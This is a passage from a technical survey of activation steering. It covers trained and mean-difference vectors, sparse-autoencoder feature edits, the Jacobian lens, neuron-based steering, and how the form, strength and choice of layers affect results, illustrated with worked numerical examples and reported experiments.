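The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along these directions, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. The edit replaces the current coordinates with the target ones and doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to all r directions.

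With r = 1, take R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 2. For h = (3, 4), the current coordinate is 3 and the target is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, so the result is (4, 4). For h = (7, 4), the target and the result are the same. Adding a fixed vector would have kept the two activations 4 units apart.

Wu and colleagues train LoReFT with the same losses as steering vectors and set r to 4. For a model with 4,096 numbers per position, each edited layer needs about 33,000 trained numbers, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector. ReFT edits activations only at the prompt's tokens. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that it therefore adds essentially no computation for each token the model generates. A variant called ReFT-r1 uses a single direction and, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), is trained to detect the concept as well as steer towards it.

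LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights, is closely related to steering with vectors. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that LoRA's effect is a sum of input-dependent shifts in the activations, each like the shift from a rank-one weight change. A LoRA of rank 8 therefore behaves like eight steering vectors whose strengths change from token to token.

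All of these methods need new training for every concept. HyperSteer, a method from 2025, avoids this by training a second network to produce the vectors. This *hypernetwork* H takes a description of the desired behaviour, such as "mention apple trees", and outputs a vector v = H(description). The experimenter adds v to the frozen language model's activations, computes the language-modelling loss on responses that fit the description, and uses the gradient to update H. Over many concepts, H learns a general mapping from descriptions to vectors. It can then produce a vector for a new concept in one run, without examples. The initial training needs examples for a large and varied set of concepts, and H may produce a poor vector for a description unlike any of them.

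### What trained vectors can do at different depths

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) used trained vectors to study reinforcement learning (RL), which improves a model by rewarding correct answers. They used RL to train a copy of each of five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as maths and coding. They then froze each original model and trained one vector per chosen layer to make the model imitate its RL-trained copy. The vectors were the same for every input and token, yet they recovered more than 85% of the improvement from RL on most tasks.

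When Cai and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, fixed vectors worked well at early and middle layers and poorly near the output. LoRA and full training of the same single layer worked at every depth. The gradients at late layers were about as large as those at early ones, so a weak training signal does not explain the failure. Instead, few layers remain after a late edit to turn a constant push into a different effect for each token. To test this explanation, they let the strength depend on the activation:

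δ(h) = σ(a · h) b

where a and b are trained vectors. This improved the results at all four late layers tested. A version with as many trained numbers but a constant strength did not, so the improvement came from varying the strength. At these layers the strength was mostly close to 0 or 1, which means that the edit switched on for some tokens and off for others.

The result is consistent with the successful late edits to plus and minus signs described earlier, because those edits affected a single decision at one token, while a fixed vector in this study had to suit every token of a long solution.

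The vectors were much worse at imitating models that had not been trained with RL, particularly when those models wrote very differently from the original model. Fixed vectors can therefore reproduce much of what RL changes, but not the effects of every kind of training.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar results for models that generate images and video. On the video model Wan2.1, fitted vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain from RL, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 69.7%. The vectors' direction mattered as well as their length. Fitted vectors raised an image-quality score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7.

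Cai and colleagues also trained one set of vectors, then another at right angles to it, and continued until they had eight sets. On a set of science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone. A trained vector is thus one of many that work, so its success does not show that it is the one direction for the behaviour. The effective vectors also lay mostly in directions along which activations normally vary little. This is another reason to doubt PCA of the activations, which looks for the directions with the most variation.

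### The dispute over estimators

A difference-of-means vector and a trained vector are applied to the network's activations in the same way. Researchers disagree about which *estimator*, or procedure for computing the vector, is better. Hewitt argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, preserve text quality better and interfere less with other behaviours, citing the papers on BiPO and RePS and a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026).

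The main argument for the difference of means is its simplicity. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses it because it is simple and well supported. The method needs only forward passes and a subtraction, with no loss, learning rate or stopping point to choose. It can also work with very little data, as Wang and colleagues found with the few short texts that Astra invented.

Training a direction doesn't always take much more data than computing one from examples. RePS used 72 pairs per concept, about as many as the 50 positive and 50 negative samples in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. Training can work with even one example, but the result then depends heavily on which example the experimenter picks. Running the backward passes and searching for good settings are larger burdens than collecting the data.

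Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the best constant shift between paired activations, and Singh and colleagues prove that it is the smallest shift that matches the averages, but neither result compares it with a vector optimised for the output. Im and Li's experiments do not include such a vector either, since their probe learns to classify activations and never uses the model's responses. The evidence for training is also limited. The RePS experiments mainly compare training losses with one another, and the buried-gold example shows a problem with one way of recording activations more than with averaging itself. Even so, training has a clear advantage for control, because it directly optimises the probability of the desired text.

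Another argument is that mean differences are more natural than trained vectors, meaning closer to the features the network itself uses. Hewitt replies that averages of high-dimensional activations are also odd objects, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally. That request is fair, and the two-dimensional example shows that a mean difference need not match what later layers use. But Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers towards four unrelated tasks when scaled to four different lengths, which shows how freely gradient descent can exploit a network. A mean difference cannot be fitted in this way, because the examples determine it completely and computing it never uses the steered output. So when a mean difference changes behaviour, it is somewhat better evidence that the network already used that direction.

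## Taking a direction from the network's own parts

A difference of means and a trained vector both need examples of each new target behaviour. A network also contains many directions that exist before anyone chooses a behaviour. Each MLP neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and each word in the vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to write it. A sparse autoencoder, trained once on unlabelled activations, provides thousands more. The experimenter then has to find the right direction among them instead of computing one.

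### Editing one feature of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

Dec(z) = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖h − Dec(z)‖² small on average. Each entry of z is a *feature*. zᵢ measures how active feature i is, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the vector that the feature contributes to the activation.

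To edit feature i, the experimenter multiplies zᵢ by a factor α, which gives a new list z′, and computes

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

The decoder never rebuilds h perfectly. If e = h − Dec(z) is the error, then h′ = Dec(z′) + e, so the edit leaves the error as it was. Because the decoder is linear, the offset b_dec cancels:

Dec(z′) − Dec(z) = W_dec (z′ − z) = (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

The edit therefore adds a steering vector along dᵢ, with a strength proportional to the feature's current activity.

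Suppose two features have the vectors d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), b_dec is zero, and the activation h = (5, 4, 1) has z = (2, 5). The decoder returns 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5, 4, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 1).

| Factor α for feature 2 | Vector added | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, −4, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 4, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 8, 0) | (11, 12, 1) |

Deleting everything along d₂ would remove more than setting α to 0. Feature 1 also extends a little in that direction, so h · d₂ is 6.2, and the deletion would remove 6.2 units instead of 5, including part of feature 1. The feature edit avoids this if the encoder has divided the activation correctly. Multiplication has no effect on a feature that is at zero, so to introduce an absent concept, the experimenter sets zᵢ to a chosen value c, which adds (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

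### Robot policies and the cost of the error

Replacing h with Dec(z′) and dropping the error would be simpler, but it makes a language model worse at predicting the next word. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually lowered performance to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

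Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measured how much performance two robot policies lose when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation at one layer. These policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers trained autoencoders that keep an average of 64 active features per activation, then tested the robots on simulated tasks with the reconstruction in place.

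| Policy and layer | Variance the autoencoder captures | Tasks completed, original | Tasks completed, rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

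An autoencoder that misses 0.1% of the variance can completely stop a robot run by OpenVLA, while a robot run by π0.5 tolerates a loss of 4%. The share of variance captured is therefore a poor guide to whether the autoencoder has kept the information that later layers use. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the output format. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can lead to the wrong bin, and the mistakes compound from one step to the next. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which small errors disturb less. In failed attempts, the OpenVLA robot usually ended up almost motionless. Its camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted it to move again.

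The robot study also had to choose which features to use. In a language model, a researcher can guess a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most. A robot's outputs are movements, so Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to events in the task. They simplified each gripper path into straight segments, using as few points as possible while staying close to the original path, and grouped similar points into events such as a grasp or a release. One method ranked features higher if their activity spiked or changed level at an event. Others ranked features by their average activity near events or over the whole task. The researchers used randomly chosen features as a baseline.

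They then edited the selected features with the error left in. In OpenVLA, suppressing or amplifying single features lowered the success rate, and features from the event-based ranking had the strongest effects. In π0.5, the vision-language part hardly responded to single-feature edits, while the movement part collapsed when they edited features from nearly any activity-based ranking. Such a collapse reveals little about what any one feature means. Even in OpenVLA, a lower success rate shows that the robot needs a feature but not what the feature represents, since editing a feature for "grasping" or one for general stability could have the same effect.

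### Suppressing a class in an image classifier

Choosing a feature is easier in an image classifier because its outputs are named classes. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last activation of the image classifier ResNet-18 before the layer that scores the ten classes. For each class, Flovik averaged each feature over that class's images and chose the feature with the largest average, ignoring sign. A single feature usually dominated the others.

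The edit changes the weights of the final layer. If cⱼ is the selected feature's contribution to activation number j, then suppressing the feature changes the weight wᵢⱼ for class i to

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

The factor does not depend on the class, so applying it to all classes is equivalent to multiplying activation j by that factor. Unlike subtracting the feature's vector, this shrinks every activation that the feature contributes to, including the parts that come from other features.

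Suppose an image's activation is (3, 2), the weights for "church" are (2, 1), and the church feature has c = (0.8, 0.1). The two numbers contribute 6 and 2 to the church score, and suppression changes the total to

6(1 − 0.8α) + 2(1 − 0.1α) = 8 − 5α

If the runner-up class's score stays at 4, the label changes once α passes 0.8. Flovik also defines a critical threshold, the α at which the class score (without its bias) reaches zero. The linear formula gives 8/5 = 1.6, but the actual threshold is 10, because the first contribution stops falling when it reaches zero at α = 1.25 and the second doesn't reach zero until α = 10. Flovik therefore treats the formula as a lower bound and also computes the threshold numerically.

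As α rises, accuracy on churches stays level and then drops sharply. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so a drop in an image's church score has no effect on accuracy until another class overtakes it. Strong suppression brought church accuracy close to zero with little effect on the other classes. Adding a vector along the same autoencoder feature to the activations worked about as well. The classifier originally labeled a picture of both a church and a golf ball "church". It switched to "golf ball" when Flovik either suppressed the church feature or amplified the golf-ball feature.

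Images of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps both activate a less dominant "tower" feature. Suppressing this feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on accuracy for churches, probably because the classifier can also recognise a church by its stained glass or steeple. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, apparently because the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against that class.

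### Features that detect and features that produce

The tower feature is active on churches, yet the classifier doesn't need it to name them. This problem is more acute in language models, where the texts that activate a feature show what the encoder responds to, but the effect of an edit depends on dᵢ and on how later layers process it. A feature that is active whenever the user writes in French may help the model parse the question without making it answer in French. Amplifying that feature could impair the model's parsing of the prompt without changing the language of the answer.

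A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when multiplied by a negative factor. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked related to blue, judging by the output words their vectors promote most directly, but the examples that activated one of them most strongly were not specific to blue. Similar descriptions are therefore weak evidence of similar effects. In tests on language models, sparse autoencoders have steered less well than prompting and fine-tuning, and choosing features by their inputs may be part of the reason.

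### The Jacobian lens

The direct way to judge what a direction produces is to estimate its effect on the output. One row of the Jacobian gives such an estimate for a single prompt, but the estimate mixes the direction's general effect with its use in that prompt. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, averages over many prompts. If hₗ,ₜ is the activation at layer l and position t, the lens for that layer is the matrix

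Jₗ = E[∂h_final,ₜ′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ]

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Jₗ therefore describes how a small change at layer l typically moves the final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. Multiplying by W_U, as in the logit lens, turns this movement into scores for words:

scores = W_U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Each row of W_U Jₗ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and has as many entries as an activation, so an experimenter can use it as a steering vector. Adding α times the row for "lightning" to the activation makes the model more likely to write "lightning", either immediately or later in the text. The experimenter doesn't need example texts about lightning. The method covers only concepts that have a single token, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases.

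The lens also allows a *swap*, which exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The experimenter expresses the relevant part of the activation as a combination of the two words' vectors and exchanges the coefficients. Suppose the vector for "ant" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (5, 4, 1). The activation equals 2 units of ant, 5 units of spider and a remainder of (0, 0, 1). After the swap, it has 5 units of ant and 2 of spider, which gives (6.2, 1.6, 1).

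The researchers made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping in a random concept of the same category made the matching answer rank first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

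A swap could also work only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8". To check for this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the swapped concept.

Other swaps were less reliable. In a test with 16 functions, such as the capital or the language of a country, the same swap had to work for every question about a given thing. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. The answer matching the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Country names worked best and number words poorly. Failures were concentrated among concepts whose vectors had a low cosine similarity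 with the original activation, so the experimenter can partly predict success before intervening.

Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model read questions about a Spanish passage changed its answer about which language the passage was in. It also changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the swap had no effect, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish. A word's direction can therefore control what a model says about a property, such as a text's language, without controlling the corresponding behaviour.

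#### What the lens reveals about mean differences

In the same paper, the researchers used the lens to split ordinary concept vectors into two parts. To get each concept vector, they recorded the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The first part was an approximation of the vector built from up to 16 word vectors, and the second was the remainder. The word-vector part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. In tests where the model had to name an item it was thinking of, they scaled both parts to the same size and swapped one item for another.

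| Vector used for the swap | Target among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| Word-vector part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The lens was built to find the effect this test measures, naming a word, so its design partly explains the gap. The prompts with an unspoken step are a harder test. On 90 of them, the word-vector part of a similar mean-difference vector changed the answer in 61% of cases, and the rest of the vector changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the word coordinates at their original values in all later processing. Much of a mean-difference vector may therefore contribute little to steering, at least when the model has a word for the target concept.

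#### How new it is, and how well it transfers

The lens combines ideas that predate the paper. Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which the researchers found captures much of the same structure, but less reliably in early layers. Earlier work had fitted a linear map for each layer, or used Jacobians to map a subject such as Miles Davis to a related object such as the trumpet. The paper's contribution is to average the effect over contexts and later tokens, and to test the resulting directions by intervening. Its title comes from a comparison with the "global workspace" of neuroscience, but steering does not depend on that comparison.

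Tests by others on small open models suggest that the method works best for simple behaviours. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, built vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to each target. The vectors worked well for behaviours such as writing in capitals, but they were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate when the behaviour was too complex for a few words to capture.

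In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent run further experiments largely on its own and write up the results. On six models, at most a quarter of a push's immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3–6% did at the deepest layers. A push at a single position fades quickly, so there is reason to repeat it at every token. The vectors for 4,096 common words spanned only 200 to 600 effective directions in the middle layers, so a push towards one word will usually raise related words too. The measurements also depend on the text used for the average, so lenses fitted on different kinds of text may give different directions.

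### Single neurons as steering vectors

A neuron's output vector can be used as a direction without training or averaging over prompts, but researchers long avoided single neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), written in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap argued that neurons should be judged by their outputs instead. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

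The example also shows that the sign matters. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of a *gate*, which is near zero for most inputs, and a second number that can be positive or negative:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector entering the block, g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The "John" neuron has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector w. An experimenter who wants to promote "John" has to add −w, because adding w would suppress it.

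Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' output vectors and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts are harder to control because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

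In the companion post, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the lens's reading of their output vectors. The selected neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The difference between the steering and detection results fits the distinction between what a neuron detects and what it produces, because the lens provides information about a neuron's output that a list of activating passages lacks.

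*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports the idea that neurons are usable units. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which were also the easiest to describe. However, the study examined neurons in normal use, whereas a steering experiment adds a neuron's vector in contexts where its gate would be shut.

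The *Neuron Persona Library* did this for all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B. It pushed each neuron's vector wₙ up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?". The push at layer L was

± α · r_L · wₙ / ‖wₙ‖

where r_L is the median length of the activations at that layer. Dividing by ‖wₙ‖ makes every push equally long relative to the activations, whatever the size of the neuron's own vector. The push started at α = 1.25 and fell in steps to 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus.

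Pushing in almost any direction can disturb a model if the push is longer than the activation, so telling how many of these identities depend on the neuron would require a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Under strong pushes, about a third of all replies changed when only the batching of prompts changed. The clear cases were more stable, and 536 of 580 reproduced across three batchings. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies without human checks. All the replies answer the same question, so a neuron that produces a new identity here may do something else on another prompt.

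## Applying the change: form, strength and timing

After choosing a site and a direction v of length 1, an experimenter still has to decide how to change the activation there. Five operations are common, and they give different results even with the same v. A simple example is v = (1, 0) and the activation a = (3, 4), which has length 5, a component of 3 along v and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v.

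| Form of change | Formula | Result | Length | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 3 | a + αv | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 0.83 |
| Removal | a − (a · v)v | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed value, c = 1 | a + (c − a · v)v | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| Rotation to cosine γ = 0.8 | ‖a‖(γv + √(1 − γ²) w) | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Replacement by b | b | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.45 |

In the rotation formula, w is the unit vector along the component of a perpendicular to v; here w = (0, 1). In the last row, b is an activation from another run.

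Addition changes every activation's component along v by the same amount, so adding 3 takes a component of 10 to 13. Setting the component to a fixed value c, such as 1, instead erases the differences between activations along v. Removal is the special case c = 0, but zero is not always neutral. If ordinary activations have a component of about 3 along v, removal gives them an unusual value, and setting the component to the average of 3 is a milder way to neutralise it.

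Addition, removal and setting a fixed value all leave the second number at 4. Rotation lowers it to 3, because it keeps the activation's length constant, so turning the activation further towards v shrinks everything else in it. Replacement swaps the whole activation for one from another run. This is useful for testing causes but imprecise for steering, because it also brings in the other run's topic and wording.

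### Strength relative to the activation

The same coefficient can be a large push at one layer and a negligible one at another. Adding 5v to (3, 4) gives (8, 4) and raises the cosine with v from 0.6 to 0.89. Adding 5v to (30, 40), which points the same way but is ten times as long, gives (35, 40) and a cosine of only 0.66. Activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so Xenos and colleagues scale the push to the activation h at each token:

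h → h + α‖h‖v

α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length, so a given α is the same relative change at every site. With α = 1, the two activations become (8, 4) and (80, 40), and both have a cosine of 0.89.

A relative strength makes the size of the push comparable, but networks also differ in how large a push they tolerate. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three models that each use a single set of weights to generate both text and images. They scaled every vector to length 1 and extended each range of strengths until outputs broke down. The table compares text-derived vectors applied to text with image-derived vectors applied to images.

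| Model | Largest strength, text | Largest strength, images | Ratio | Text activations' length relative to image activations' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 100 | 10 | 10 | about 1 |
| Emu3.5 | 25 | 1.5 | 17 | about 19 |
| Liquid | 25 | 0.5 | 50 | about 3 |

In Emu3.5, the difference in activation length accounts for nearly all of the gap between the strength ranges for text and images. In UniAR it accounts for almost none, so setting strength relative to activation length would still require a separate range for each kind of output. When steering images, the researchers also needed ranges 1.5 to 3.3 times as wide for text-derived vectors as for image-derived vectors of the same length.

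### The response curve

As strength increases, a steered output usually stays the same at first, then shows the intended change, then breaks down. The restaurant review with the bland desserts, described earlier, went through the first two phases.

Zeng and colleagues traced the later phases for eight concepts, including happy versus sad and clean versus dirty. A judge model compared each steered output with the unsteered one and chose which showed more of the concept. For text, the success rate peaked at 40% of the range, where fluency was about three quarters of its unsteered level. Beyond that point, fluency collapsed and the concept also became harder to find. The judge had instructions to overlook broken writing, so the decline does not only reflect worse prose. Images degraded more gradually, and at 60% of the range they kept about 90% of their coherence while the success rate was above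 90% of its maximum.

An average across prompts does not show the strength at which each prompt's response changes. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the share of responses that asked for clarification rose smoothly from 40% to 86% as the strength increased. Each response either asks for clarification or does not, so the smooth rise means that different prompts change at different strengths. A strength that suits most prompts can therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others.

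Xenos and colleagues chose the strength for emotions and personality traits by trying relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Of those that kept both fluency and task relevance above 85%, they chose the one with the strongest effect.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's angle and length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two changes in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

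To find out whether an activation's direction or its length carries a concept, they trained three probes for each concept: one on the original activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The first two were almost equally accurate at every layer, while the third stayed near chance. This suggests that, for these concepts, the information a linear probe can read is in the activation's direction.

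To study steering, they changed every token's activation three quarters of the way through each network and compared two edits that reach the same angle. One is the rotation in the table above. The other is addition with a strength calculated separately for each token. For an activation of length r whose cosine with v is c, the strength that gives a cosine of γ is

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

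For (3, 4) and γ = 0.8, α is 2.33 and the result is (5.33, 4). This points in the same direction as the rotated activation (4, 3) but is a third longer.

At large angles, rotation raised perplexity much more than the other edit did, and it reduced accuracy more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the rotated activation by a factor β, which changes only its length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the target behaviour moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all values of β. The best β was the largest they tried, so a larger value might work better.

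They suggest that a strongly rotated activation of fixed length has too little capacity left for other information. The geometry partly supports this. An activation that starts at right angles to v keeps only 71% of its original content after rotation to γ = 0.7, and 86% with β = 1.2. But the next block in the models they used rescales the activation before processing it, so the rescaled input is the same for any β. The length matters afterwards, when the block adds its output to the stream. A larger β makes the original content larger relative to what later blocks add in response to the edit. This would explain the benefit without any limit on capacity, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

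Length made a large difference only at large angles, so the damage depends on angle as well as length. The paper's summary, that angle controls the concept and length controls stability, is therefore too simple. In another of its comparisons, adding the same vector to every token and then restoring each activation's original length gave results that hardly differed from those of plain addition. Length therefore seems to matter most when the method forces every token to the same angle, including tokens whose activations would barely turn if a fixed vector were added.

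The results give little reason to prefer a method just because it rotates activations. In the experiments by Xenos and colleagues, rotating activations within a fixed plane raised the emotion score of Llama-3.1-8B only from 16.5 to 18.1, while adding a difference of means gave a score of 58.6. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation.

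### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

An experimenter can change the activations of the prompt, the generated text, or both. A change to the prompt affects later tokens through attention, while a change to the generated text is applied again at every step. Aparin and Gaintseva edit every position. Zeng and colleagues edit only the generated tokens for images, but for text they also edit the words in the prompt that name the subject.

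Reapplying the change can cause problems in long conversations, because each steered answer becomes part of the context for the next. Xenos and colleagues tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using strengths they had chosen on the first turn. The table gives the share of replies that showed the target concept and the share that were fluent, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

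| Method | Concept present, start → end | Fluent, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% |
| Filtered mean difference | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% |

The filtered vector, the paper's own method, removes from the mean difference the directions along which other concepts vary. With the plain vector, replies fell into repetition loops. A strength that is acceptable for one answer can evidently be too high for twenty, and filtering delays the repetition but does not prevent it. When given the instruction, by contrast, the model kept writing well but gradually stopped following it.

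### One layer, a band or all of them

Zeng and colleagues compared seven choices of layers in each model. In UniAR, which has 36 layers, they were:

- a single layer: 9, 18 or 27, counting from zero
- a band of four layers: 7–10, 16–19 or 25–28
- all 36 layers.

Steering a band of layers had a stronger effect than steering a single layer. But the researchers used the same strengths per layer in both cases, so a band of four layers received four pushes instead of one. The comparison therefore does not show whether spreading a push over several layers works better than making one larger push at a single layer.

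Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, show how quickly such pushes can add up. They steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. In both models the most effective layers lay in a middle band and had similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama. Four vectors of equal length with that similarity add up to one 3.4 times as long:

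√(4 + 12 × 0.65) = 3.4

This ignores what the layers in between do to each push, but it gives an idea of the scale. When the researchers steered Llama at the four layers with the largest average individual effects, the probability of the fitting answer fell by 4.0 percentage points and perplexity rose by 143. When they instead divided the strength at each layer by the square root of the number of layers, which halved it, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3.2.

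Intervening at more layers also made more correct answers wrong. Over 2,400 test cases, half at full strength and half with the strength reduced by this rule, the same way of choosing layers made 12 correct answers wrong with one layer and 249 with five. With five layers, it corrected only 228 wrong answers.

#### Choosing layers for each input

The best layers to steer differ from one question to the next. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question, which requires knowing the fitting answer, and then trained a small network to predict good layers from the prompt. On questions where the unsteered model gave the fitting answer a probability below 99%, steering at the predicted layers raised that probability by an average of 26.3 percentage points in Llama, compared with 22.6 for the best fixed set from the training questions. In Aya, the gains were nearly equal,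 at 13.8 and 13.4 points.

Most of this gain is possible without choosing layers separately for each question. As a control, the researchers prepared two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where "yes" fits the trait and one for questions where "no" does, and used a classifier to predict which case applied. When both methods could also vary the number of layers, the fixed sets did as well as or better than the layer predictor in 19 of 24 comparisons. However, preparing them took 155 times as many trial runs as the predictor needed. With equal numbers of runs, the predictor did better in 8 of 12 comparisons in Llama but in none in Aya.

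The control also shows that the test is limited, because the classifier was wrong in only 3.4% of cases and could have answered the questions without any steering. The study does not show that choosing layers per input would help with open-ended text, which has no single token to predict.

The method that varies the number of layers adds them one at a time and stops when another brings no gain. It had about the same average gain over all questions as always using three layers (8.8 points against 8.6), but perplexity rose by 2.0 instead of 3.2. Nearly all of this improvement in perplexity came from one trait in Llama.

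### Feedback from one layer to the next

Steering several layers at once can overshoot because the experimenter usually computes each layer's vector on the unsteered network. The vector at layer 20 then covers the full gap between activations on, say, toxic and harmless text, even though steering at layer 19 has already closed part of it. To avoid this, the experimenter can steer the first layer, compute the next layer's vector from the gap that remains, and continue upwards.

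Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, extend this procedure with a standard method from engineering, the PID controller, which thermostats and autopilots use to reach a target. If r(k) is the gap between the class averages at layer k, the vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The first term is ordinary steering. The second grows as long as a gap persists, so it corrects errors that the first term alone would leave. The third weakens the push when the gap closes quickly, which limits overshoot. Suppose the gaps along one direction are 4, 3 and 2 at layers 0, 1 and 2, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05. The push at layer 2 is then 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65, compared with 2 for ordinary steering.

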